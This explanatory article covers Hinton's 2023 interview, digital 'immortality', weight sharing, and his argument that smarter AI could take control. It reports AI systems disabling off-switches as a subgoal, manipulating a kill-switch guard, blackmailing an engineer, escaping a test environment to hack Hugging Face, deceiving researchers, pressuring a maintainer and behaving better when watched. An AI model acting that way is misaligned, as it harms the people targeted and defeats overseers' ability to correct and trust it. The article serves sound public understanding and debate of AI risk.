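# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 Guardian interview on digital intelligence and "the secret of immortality"

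## Hinton's departure from Google and the interview

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has spent about fifty years working on artificial neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. In May 2023, days after his departure from Google became public, he gave the Guardian an interview about a recent and uncomfortable change of mind. He had long assumed the brain learned better than computer models, and that the models would improve by imitating it. He now thought the machines might already have the better method, because copies of a digital mind can share what they learn and the mind can outlast the hardware it runs on. He also doubted people could stay in control of such minds. The Guardian put his line about immortality in the headline.

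Hinton, then 75, had begun working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). The choice was unpopular because most AI researchers then thought that intelligence was fundamentally reasoning, and that a machine would reason by applying logical rules to symbols. Hinton preferred to simulate a network of brain cells and let it learn. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train such networks. Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea, and others had proposed versions of it in the 1970s.

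Hinton became widely known late in his career. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that won the main competition for recognising objects in photographs. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it to Google for $44 million in 2013, when Hinton was 65. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties and was never going to earn it as an academic. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and in 2024 he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. By the time he left Google he was a vice president and engineering fellow, and journalists routinely called him the "godfather of AI".

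### Neural networks in plain words

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. The connection strengths, called weights, are adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned. Hinton described a weight to Bartlett as the number of votes one unit gives for whether another should turn on. Going from 2.4 votes to 2.5 would be "a little bit of learning".

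Programmers write the code that tells the network how to learn, but the network learns its weights from data rather than having them set by hand. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said that the finished system is "not something that anybody programmed" and that its makers do not know exactly how it will work.

Training a neural network requires a way to tell which weights to raise and which to lower. For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 2.4 and 1.0 outputs 2.4 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 4.4. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the gap, the error is 0.18. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Each entry is the gap (4.4 − 5 = −0.6) times the corresponding input, which gives −0.6 and −1.2. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers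 the error, and the second weight has twice the effect of the first. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its gradient entry gives 2.46 and 1.12. The output becomes 4.7 and the error falls to 0.045. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times on different examples.

With one unit, computing the gradient takes only school calculus. It is harder in a network with many layers, because a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers that come after it. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, works out how much each unit in the last layer contributed to it, uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the input. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the effect would take a trillion runs for a network with a trillion weights. It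 is not known whether the brain does anything comparable. Brain cells also change the strengths of their connections, Hinton told Bartlett, but nobody knows how they get the signal to increase or decrease them.

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. People often dismiss this as autocomplete, and Hinton partly agrees. In TMTPost's 2025 interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he explained that old autocomplete kept a table of common phrases, where it would look up "chips" after "fish and". A language model instead converts each word into a long list of numbers that represent features of its meaning, and its weights hold what it has learned about how the features of the words so far predict the features of the next one. Hinton thinks that predicting very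 well forces the model to understand, because it has to grasp a question to predict the first word of the answer. Some scientists still call this a statistical trick, as he acknowledged in the Nobel interview, and whether language models understand is not settled.

### The first week of May 2023

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. On 9 May he gave the reasons for his wider change of mind in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). A Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, which for years had been his private test of whether a system really understood anything. ChatGPT seemed to have thousands of times more knowledge than any person, with about a trillion connections against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain. A couple of months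 earlier, he had also become convinced that digital systems had a better learning algorithm than the brain, in particular because copies of one model can share what they learn far faster than people can. He came to this last idea at Google, while studying whether language models could run on analog hardware to save energy. He told Bartlett that the insight came over "a eureka month or two" rather than in a single moment.

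News of Hinton's departure reached the public over five days, starting on Monday 1 May, when the New York Times published an interview with him by Cade Metz. Prakash's article from the same day focuses mostly on what Hinton said in that interview about misuse: fake text and images, lost jobs, and "bad actors" who are hard to stop. He said he regretted his life's work and consoled himself that someone else would have done it anyway.

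Two more interviews, published on Tuesday 2 May, dealt with the nature of the machines. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, which dates the conversation to the Monday, Hinton contrasted biological systems with digital ones. He said the digital ones were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned, a comparison he has used in some form ever since. He added that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but soon might be. He was blunter with MIT Technology Review. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reports that he told the magazine he had "suddenly switched" his views about whether machines would overtake human intelligence. He now thought they were very close to doing so, and asked how people would survive it.

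On Wednesday 3 May, Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference at MIT. The programme lists his half-hour session as *The Future of Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). He told the audience that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He also explained why he was nevertheless keeping his investments in AI, according to the magazine's press release (MIT Technology Review, 2023).

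The Guardian feature is dated Friday 5 May, although Fortune quoted the interview a day earlier in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). Hinton told the Guardian that he had spent fifty years trying to make computer models that learn a bit like the brain, and had realised only very recently that the big models are "actually much better than the brain". He asked readers to imagine something as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above a frog. He thought keeping such a system off the internet would not help much, since it could still get people to do things by talking to them. He had no remedy to offer, and wished he had one as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon.

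The headline was "We've discovered the secret of immortality. The bad news is it's not for us". Hinton had said nearly the same thing on stage at EmTech two days before. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him as saying "We’ve figured out how to build beings that are immortal" and then "So we’ve got immortality, but it’s not for us." Between those two remarks, Hinton included a condition that the headline leaves out. He said that a digital intelligence does not die with its hardware if someone can find another piece of hardware that runs the same instructions. He was describing a property of software, not a discovery about how to live longer. The EmTech version was also darker, because he had just said that a digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He was still using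 the line two years later, when he told Bartlett that the problem of immortality had been solved, "but it’s only for digital things".

### Why he left

Hinton told Bartlett that he left Google mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire; he was finding it harder to program and making more mistakes. Most coverage said instead that he quit to warn about AI. In the TMTPost interview he said he had always planned to retire at 75, and that he chose the timing so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. He told Bartlett that he timed it for the MIT conference. The two events were two days apart, so both accounts could be true. He also told the BBC that week, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," so the retirement explanation does not appear to be a later revision.

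Google had not stopped Hinton from speaking publicly, and by his account it encouraged him to stay and do whatever work he liked on AI safety. He still felt constrained, telling PBS that someone who takes a company's money ought to think about how his public statements will affect it, and that he preferred not to have to. When the interviewer asked what he could now say that he couldn't have said a few months before, he answered, "Not much, really."

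He was also irritated by the idea that he had left in protest. On the day the New York Times article appeared, he wrote on Twitter that Metz had wrongly implied he left so that he could criticise Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post, which ends "Google has acted very responsibly." He told the BBC that his praise for the company would be more credible now that he did not work there. He told PBS that the story of his leaving over Google's bad behaviour was "more or less the opposite of the truth".

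His praise was qualified. In the Guardian interview he said that Google was behaving as responsibly as one could expect within a capitalist system, which is a lower standard than behaving well. In 2025 he told Bartlett that Google had been right to hold back its early chatbots, but added that the company may have done so to protect its reputation.

### The argument in order

Hinton's case came out in pieces over several interviews. Put together, it has four steps.

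1. **Digital copies can pool what they learn.** Many copies of one model, all with the same weights, can study different material and then share the results directly. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is slow.

2. **Digital intelligence may therefore surpass ours.** "Digital intelligence" is Hinton's term for a learned system that runs identically on any suitable digital hardware. He contrasts it with biological intelligence, a mind whose knowledge is bound to one particular brain. The first kind can draw on far more experience than any single person could have, and he expects it to become much the more intelligent of the two.

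3. **Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.** To the Guardian he said he did not know "any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". By the Nobel interview in December 2024 he had softened this to not many, and named one good example, a baby controlling its mother.

4. **So people may lose control.** The outcome he fears is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. He presented this as a possibility and not a forecast. "We just don’t know", he told PBS, and he compared predicting the future to looking into fog, with a wall at about five years.

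## Why digital copies can pool their learning and outlast their hardware

### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton drew the distinction behind the first two steps of the argument in a December 2022 paper, shortly before he changed his mind. He pointed out that ordinary computing keeps software separate from hardware. Chips with the same instruction set can run the same program and get the same results. A trained neural network is a program plus a list of weights, so it can move between machines like any other file. Hinton called the knowledge in such a network immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

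Mortal computation is learned computation that works only on the hardware it was learned on and disappears with it. An analog chip, for example, might store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and add with much less energy than a digital chip, which has to switch large numbers of transistors. But no two components are exactly alike, so one set to 2.4 might behave like 2.6 on one chip and 2.3 on another. A network that learns on the first chip will adapt to that chip's quirks, and its settings will then give wrong answers on the second. Brains have the same problem, since no two have the same wiring.

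The analog hardware that Hinton was studying at Google to save energy needs a learning method that works without an accurate model of the hardware, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog chips, according to the abstract of his 25 May 2023 lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence", in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Using analog hardware would also mean giving up exact copies. In the spring of 2023 Hinton realised that what he was preparing to give up were advantages that existing AI already had over the brain. That autumn, in *CBMM10 Panel*, a discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he said he no longer really believed that making AI more like the brain would improve it.

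### How copies share what they learn

Suppose N copies of a network start with the same weights, w. One round of shared learning goes like this:

1. Each copy receives different data.
2. Copy i uses backpropagation to compute its own gradient, g_i.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and take the average.
4. Every copy makes the same change: w ← w − η(1/N)Σg_i. Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

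Suppose two copies both start with weights w = (1.0, 2.0) and use a learning rate of η = 0.1. The first copy's data give the gradient (4, 0), which would lower the first weight and leave the second unchanged. The second copy's data give (0, −2), which would raise only the second weight. The average gradient is (2, −1). Multiplying it by η gives (0.2, −0.1), and subtracting that from w leaves both copies at (0.8, 2.1), so each copy has changed one weight because of data that only the other copy processed.

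Hinton sometimes describes this as averaging weights and sometimes as averaging weight changes. For a single plain step, both give the same result. On its own, the first copy would have moved to (0.6, 2.0) and the second to (1.0, 2.2), which again average to (0.8, 2.1). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes this equivalence, which holds when every copy takes exactly one step on the same amount of data. If the copies take several steps before averaging, each computes its later gradients from a different starting point, and the equivalence no longer holds.

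The example also shows that pooling dilutes each copy's changes. The first copy's data alone would have lowered the first weight by 0.4, but the shared step lowered it by only 0.2. Hinton was simplifying when he said at the EmTech conference, as Brown reports, that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". With equal amounts of data, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error, so the copies end up exactly where one network would be if it took a single step on all the data together. The extra copies save time, since a thousand of them can get through in a day what would take one copy almost three years.

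Developers already train large models this way. The standard method is *data-parallel* training, in which every copy contributes a gradient at every step.

### Teaching by imitation

People can't average their brains, so they share knowledge by teaching. Hinton compares this with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word in a sentence. The student makes its own predictions, and training adjusts its weights so that those predictions move closer to the teacher's. The student doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, and it can have a completely different design or run on different hardware. That makes distillation the natural way to transfer knowledge from an ageing analog computer, though the lecture abstract calls education "a slow and painful process". A human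 pupil gets less information than a student network, because a human teacher supplies only the words she chose, not the probabilities of all the words she might have chosen.

A rough estimate of the gap starts from the assumption that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, can send another copy 16 trillion bits in one exchange, or 160 billion times as much as a sentence. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, nonstop, would need about 25,000 years to convey that much. Hinton's own figures are looser. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put an exchange between trillion-connection copies at around a trillion bits. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, calls digital systems "millions of times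 more efficient than us at sharing information".

The number of bits sent is only a rough measure of learning. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes several ways of shrinking the exchange. Developers can send each number at 4 bits instead of 32, transmit only the largest changes, or let copies work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. These methods often cause only a modest loss of quality, so much of the traffic must be redundant. A sentence can also teach more than its 100 bits suggest, because it draws on what the listener already knows. But these corrections hardly matter, because the copies would still be ahead by a factor of 160,000 even if only one in a million of the bits they exchange were useful.

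The line between copying and teaching may also be less sharp than Hinton makes it. In *Hinton*, a post and comments on the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023) argued that engineers could scan an analog chip, build an inexact replica and then correct it by distillation, which might work better than distillation alone. Kleiner's reading of the 2022 paper allows for this, because Hinton's wording fits two interpretations. A mortal computation may be an ordinary one whose details nobody outside knows, in which case a good enough scan would help, or it may rely on physical properties that go beyond conventional computing.

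### What "immortal" means

Hinton's word "immortality" covers three different claims: that the weights persist in storage, that someone can restart the system on new hardware, and that an individual survives. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

| What happens | Weights persist | System can restart | Individual survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre burns down, but backups of the weights and memories exist elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
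| The developer retires the model and keeps its weights | Yes | Yes, if someone pays to run it | Disputed |
| Someone erases the model's outside memories but keeps the weights | Yes | Yes, without those memories | Doubtful |
| Someone deletes every copy of the weights | No | No | No |

The weights last only if people keep them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi pointed out that this makes the models' survival depend on the company's, and suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over preserving the weights if it fails.

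Keeping a model running costs more than storing its file. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and others can apply for access, but the company has not promised the same for every later model.

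Memories stored outside the weights complicate things further. A chatbot may keep notes on its user in an ordinary database. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen, so what they learn must be stored elsewhere. If that store is lost, the restarted system will have the same general knowledge and abilities but none of its history, a little like a person who remembers nothing since leaving school. If two machines start from the same weights and then gather different memories, it is not obvious which of them, if either, continues the original.

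Hinton's technical case supports the claim that a digital intelligence can be stored and restarted, but he sometimes writes as if it also established that the intelligence survives. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), an abstract for a talk that November, Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. In the Bristol abstract, he says that immortality may give them a different outlook on life. Both remarks assume a subject with something to gain from lasting, and being able to restore a system from a backup does not show that such a subject exists.

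Kleiner argues that current AI is not conscious. The argument assumes computational functionalism, the view that consciousness is a kind of computation. If that computation were a program, anything conscious would have to be able to carry out the program's basic instructions. Some animals are presumably conscious, and nobody can program them. So consciousness must be a mortal computation, and today's AI runs only immortal ones. The weak point is the claim that two systems must have the same basic instructions to do the same computation. Many functionalists would reject that, since the attraction of their view is that very different materials can carry out the same computation. Kleiner also allows that a digital machine might be able to realise a mortal computation.

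### From sharing to superiority

Pooling explains why a chatbot can know more than any person. Hinton also uses it to argue that digital intelligence is simply better. At EmTech, he said that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. That is plausible, but it is mainly an argument about breadth. The same week, in remarks Taylor quotes, he told the BBC that GPT-4 eclipsed people in general knowledge but was "not as good" at reasoning. He expected its reasoning to improve quickly, and it did, though pooling alone does not guarantee that.

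Hinton's other argument, which he gave PBS, is that models know far more than any person with far fewer connections, so their learning algorithm may be better. His figure for how much more they know was an impression, not a measurement. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that he told MIT Technology Review "hundreds of times more", not thousands. But the comparison doesn't separate how well a system learns from how much it has had to learn from. A model trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes might know more even with a worse algorithm.

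**Copies have to stay alike.** Averaging works because the weight in a given position does the same job in every copy. This is generally not true of two networks trained separately, so averaging their weights would usually ruin both. GPT-4 and Gemini, for example, could not pool their learning this way and would have to use distillation instead. The advantage Hinton describes therefore applies only to copies of the same model.

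Even copies that begin alike drift apart if they train separately for long. This matters when they are in distant data centres, where exchanging gradients at every step is slow. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train alone for a number of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result as if it were a gradient. Drift lowers the quality of the result. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing power, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the computation for the same result. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) allows the copies to differ slightly, but it has to keep the differences small.

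Within those limits, recent results support Hinton's view. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a training method that lets sites carry on when others fail or fall behind. The method matched ordinary training on text and image tests for models of up to 9 billion weights. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, adds that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

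Pooling over the ordinary internet is less advanced. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections would take 5,000 years without such tricks. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models. *ImportAI 449* describes a later run, Covenant 72B, which involved about 20 participants with eight high-end chips each. So far, the pooling that Hinton compares to 10,000 people all learning at once happens almost entirely inside large data centres.

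**Chatbots do not normally learn from their conversations.** Developers train a model, freeze its weights and release it. If a user explains something to one copy of a chatbot, the explanation does not reach the other copies. The company may use the conversation to train a later version, but that can take months. One practical reason for freezing the weights is that a model's paperwork no longer applies once they change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one particular set of weights.

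Copies that keep learning may also forget what they learned earlier. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. When each lesson repeated the fact in the same words, the model with 4 billion weights ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When each lesson restated the fact in 24 varied ways, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, not on how they had taught the fact being tested. Even among facts that the repetition-trained model could no longer use at all, the median fact's statement kept 69% of the boost in probability it had received from training. These models are small and the result may not carry over to large ones,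 but it suggests that continuous learning by a fleet of deployed copies needs a way to limit forgetting as well as fast communication.

A child can learn to recognize a new animal from a few examples, while an untrained neural network may need thousands. At the CBMM panel, Hinton replied that this compares an MIT undergraduate with a network that knows nothing. He said there is "not nearly so much difference" between the student and a large language model on a new task. Both start with a great deal of relevant knowledge, which lets them learn from a few examples.

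That is a good answer to the objection, but it is in tension with the argument from pooling. When a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, its weights do not change. Averaging pools only the slower learning that happens in the weights. To share what they picked up quickly, copies would have to exchange notes in words, which they could do very fast, or wait for more training.

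Digital intelligence takes a lot of energy to run, as Hinton concedes. He told the panel that it is probably a better form of intelligence that "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive" and needed people to create it. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes data centres drawing 240 and 350 megawatts, with plans to reach 1.2 and 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest aluminium smelters. The comparison is a little unfair, because one training run serves every copy of a model while each human brain has to learn from scratch. Energy limits how many digital minds people can run, but it is little guide to how capable each one can be.

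In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) go further and argue that artificial general intelligence may require the kind of computation Hinton decided against. One reason they give is that in a conventional computer, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. A machine that computes inside its memory avoids most of that power use. They also argue that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to the effort to persist. Living things think with particular bodies, in surroundings that could kill them, so they have a stake in persisting that a program lacks if it can always move to another machine.

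The energy argument is easier to answer. As the gears to ascension observed, computing inside memory is enough to save the energy, and a chip that does this can still be copied. The argument from life shows how intelligence arose on Earth but not that this is the only way it could arise, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023 on ordinary digital chips. A robot with digital weights could also have a body and still share what it learns. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the CBMM panel, thinks at least part of what people know how to do has to come from having a body, but he also counted the ability to pass on learning as "batches of parameters" among the machines' unfair advantages.

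## Whether people could control something more intelligent

A machine could be more intelligent than people without controlling them. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but has no power over any of them. Hinton connected intelligence to control through an observation about who controls whom and an argument about what would help a machine achieve its goals.

### Frogs, viruses and babies

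Hinton told the Guardian that he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He had in mind a gap in intelligence as large as the one between people and frogs. Frogs have no say in whether people drain their pond, and people can drain it without disliking the frogs.

The interview in The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) began ten minutes after the New York Times announced Hinton's departure from Google. In it he already named a mother and her baby as the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He ruled out Covid because the virus disrupts human life without being in charge of it. He took little comfort from the baby, because a mother can't stand to hear her baby cry and cares a great deal about its welfare, and because the gap in intelligence between them is smaller than the one he expected between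 people and AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought there were plenty of exceptions. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, LeCun wrote on Twitter that most people can happily lead a group smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are.

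That is a fair answer to what Hinton told the Guardian, but not to the version he used later. In the TMTPost interview, he limited the claim to *much* less intelligent things controlling *much* more intelligent ones. A minister and her adviser are about equal by that standard. The adviser also wants his salary and can go to prison, so the minister's authority rests on a society of people roughly as clever as he is. An AI would not necessarily be constrained in the same way.

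The narrower claim is harder to refute partly because there are so few cases to test it on. Most of the large gaps in intelligence on Earth are between humans and other animals, and those animals didn't design humans, choose what humans would want, or test many versions before releasing one. People do all of this with AI, though imperfectly. The lack of examples is a reason to worry, but it is weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

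### Control as a subgoal

A subgoal is an aim that an agent adopts because it helps to achieve another aim. In Hinton's example, someone who wants to get to America first has to get to an airport. AI agents act in the world as well as answering questions, and developers let them form subgoals because this makes them far more useful. He worries that some subgoals help with almost any task. An agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and more control usually makes the work easier. He told the Spectator that babies discover the usefulness of control early. A baby in a highchair drops its spoon, watches its mother pick it up, and drops it again, because control over her helps it get other things.

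This could happen in a machine even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it keeps running, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 per cent. An agent whose only goal is to complete the task will therefore disable the switch, unless doing so lowers its chance of success by more than 18 percentage points in some other way.

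LeCun's more basic objection, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, is that there is no evidence that intelligence brings a desire for self-preservation or dominance. Hinton largely agrees. Brown reports that at EmTech, Hinton said people have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI does not. But he argues that a machine could seek control without any such drive, as a means to whatever other goal it has.

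The disagreement is then about how single-mindedly an agent pursues its task. An agent will choose not to disable the switch if its goals give enough weight to leaving it alone. LeCun thinks engineers can build in such limits, but Hinton doubts that the limits will constrain something much smarter than the people who wrote them.

Hinton also told the Spectator why a drive for power might appear even if nobody built one in. If several AI systems could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would displace the others, much as a more infectious variant of a virus does, and being nice to humans might not help a system compete. This could happen only if systems copied themselves without permission and differed in how well they did it. As long as companies decide which models run on their computers, they also decide which ones spread, and they tend to favour models that customers like.

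In a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, Hinton described an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that killing them was probably not what they meant.

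A more intelligent system is less likely to misunderstand what people want, but it could understand this without caring about it. Hinton said that greater intelligence might make people safer if AI's main concern were human well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that would be the way to get things done.

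### Persuasion

Hinton thinks an AI with a reason to avoid being switched off could prevent it just by talking to people, so he thought keeping AI off the internet would offer little protection. At EmTech he said that models can learn manipulation from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli, and that people would not notice they were being manipulated.

He used the same argument with TMTPost against a kill switch, an idea he attributed to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Hinton said a much smarter AI would tell the person guarding the switch that turning the AI off would stop the electricity and starve the world, and the guard would leave it on. He gave the example of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Donald Trump did not enter the building, but Hinton said Trump persuaded others to.

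The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because many in that crowd had supported Trump for years and the attack did not keep him in office. A company could also give the switch to several people who never talk to the AI, which would prevent the conversation Hinton imagines between the AI and the guard. Protecting everyone else is harder, because an AI that nobody talks to is not much use, and a popular one talks to millions of people, any of whom might do something for it.

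### The incidents of 2026

Hinton's favourite evidence in 2025 was a model that tried to blackmail an engineer. Someone had deliberately given the model emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, along with information that he might switch it off. The case therefore shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Ma reports Hinton as saying that the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they found ways to work together and then deceived the researchers about what they had done.

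The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Hinton's carbon dioxide example involves the same gap between knowing what people want and acting on it.

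Both cases support a central part of the subgoal argument. To complete their tasks, the agents took steps that nobody wanted, some of them deceptive. But the tasks involved hacking, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Neither account describes an agent trying to gain lasting power over people. People could also still intervene. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

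Later tests are hard to interpret. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected that someone was watching.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew a calmer conclusion. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that the Hugging Face attack revealed two engineering problems. Testers had not isolated the agents properly, and developers had to tell the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. The second is Hinton's subgoal problem, but the two men disagree about whether it is routine engineering. Huang also said that if laboratories really have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

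### Maternal instincts

By 2025 Hinton had decided that people should stop trying to stay in charge. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas that August, he said companies' plans to keep AI submissive would fail because much smarter systems would find ways around them. His alternative took as its model the exception that had given him so little comfort in 2023. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than they are, Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

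He explained the idea more fully to TMTPost. Evolution gave mothers a strong instinct to respond to their babies. Developers would have to build something equally strong into a machine, so that it cared more about people than about itself. The machine might be able to rewrite its own code, but it would not want to remove its concern for people, because it would see that they would suffer. Hinton thinks most mothers would, for the same reason, refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off. If one AI mother turned against people, the others would have to restrain it.

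The point about rewriting is plausible. It uses the same logic as the subgoal argument, since an agent judges any change to itself by what it cares about now. But an agent with flawed values would have the same reason to keep them. A machine that cared about people's safety but not their freedom might resist correction just as firmly, in order to keep them safe.

The analogy also depends on a loose sense of "control". A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats and when it sees a doctor. People in the baby's position would be well cared for but not in charge. Hinton accepts this, and expects the leaders of the big technology companies to dislike it.

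Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher and a longtime friend of Hinton's, dislikes it too. She told CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. LeCun said Hinton had arrived at a simplified version of LeCun's own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's design, a system can pursue only the goals people give it, within fixed guardrails. These include empathy, subservience to humans and many simple rules, such as not running people over. Hinton wants something close to empathy too, but he thinks subservience cannot last.

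None of them has shown how to build such a system. In November 2025 Hinton was asked whether work on his proposal had begun and answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tried the idea in a very small simulated world, with the roles reversed. The network that has to learn to care is the child, and another network acts as its mother.

When people in this world get thirsty, the child can bring them water or continue a task that earns it a reward. The mother stops its harmful actions and teaches it to score each possible action from 0 to 1 according to how it will affect other people, now and later. After she leaves, the child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none reaches 0.5, and it chooses among those based on its own reward.

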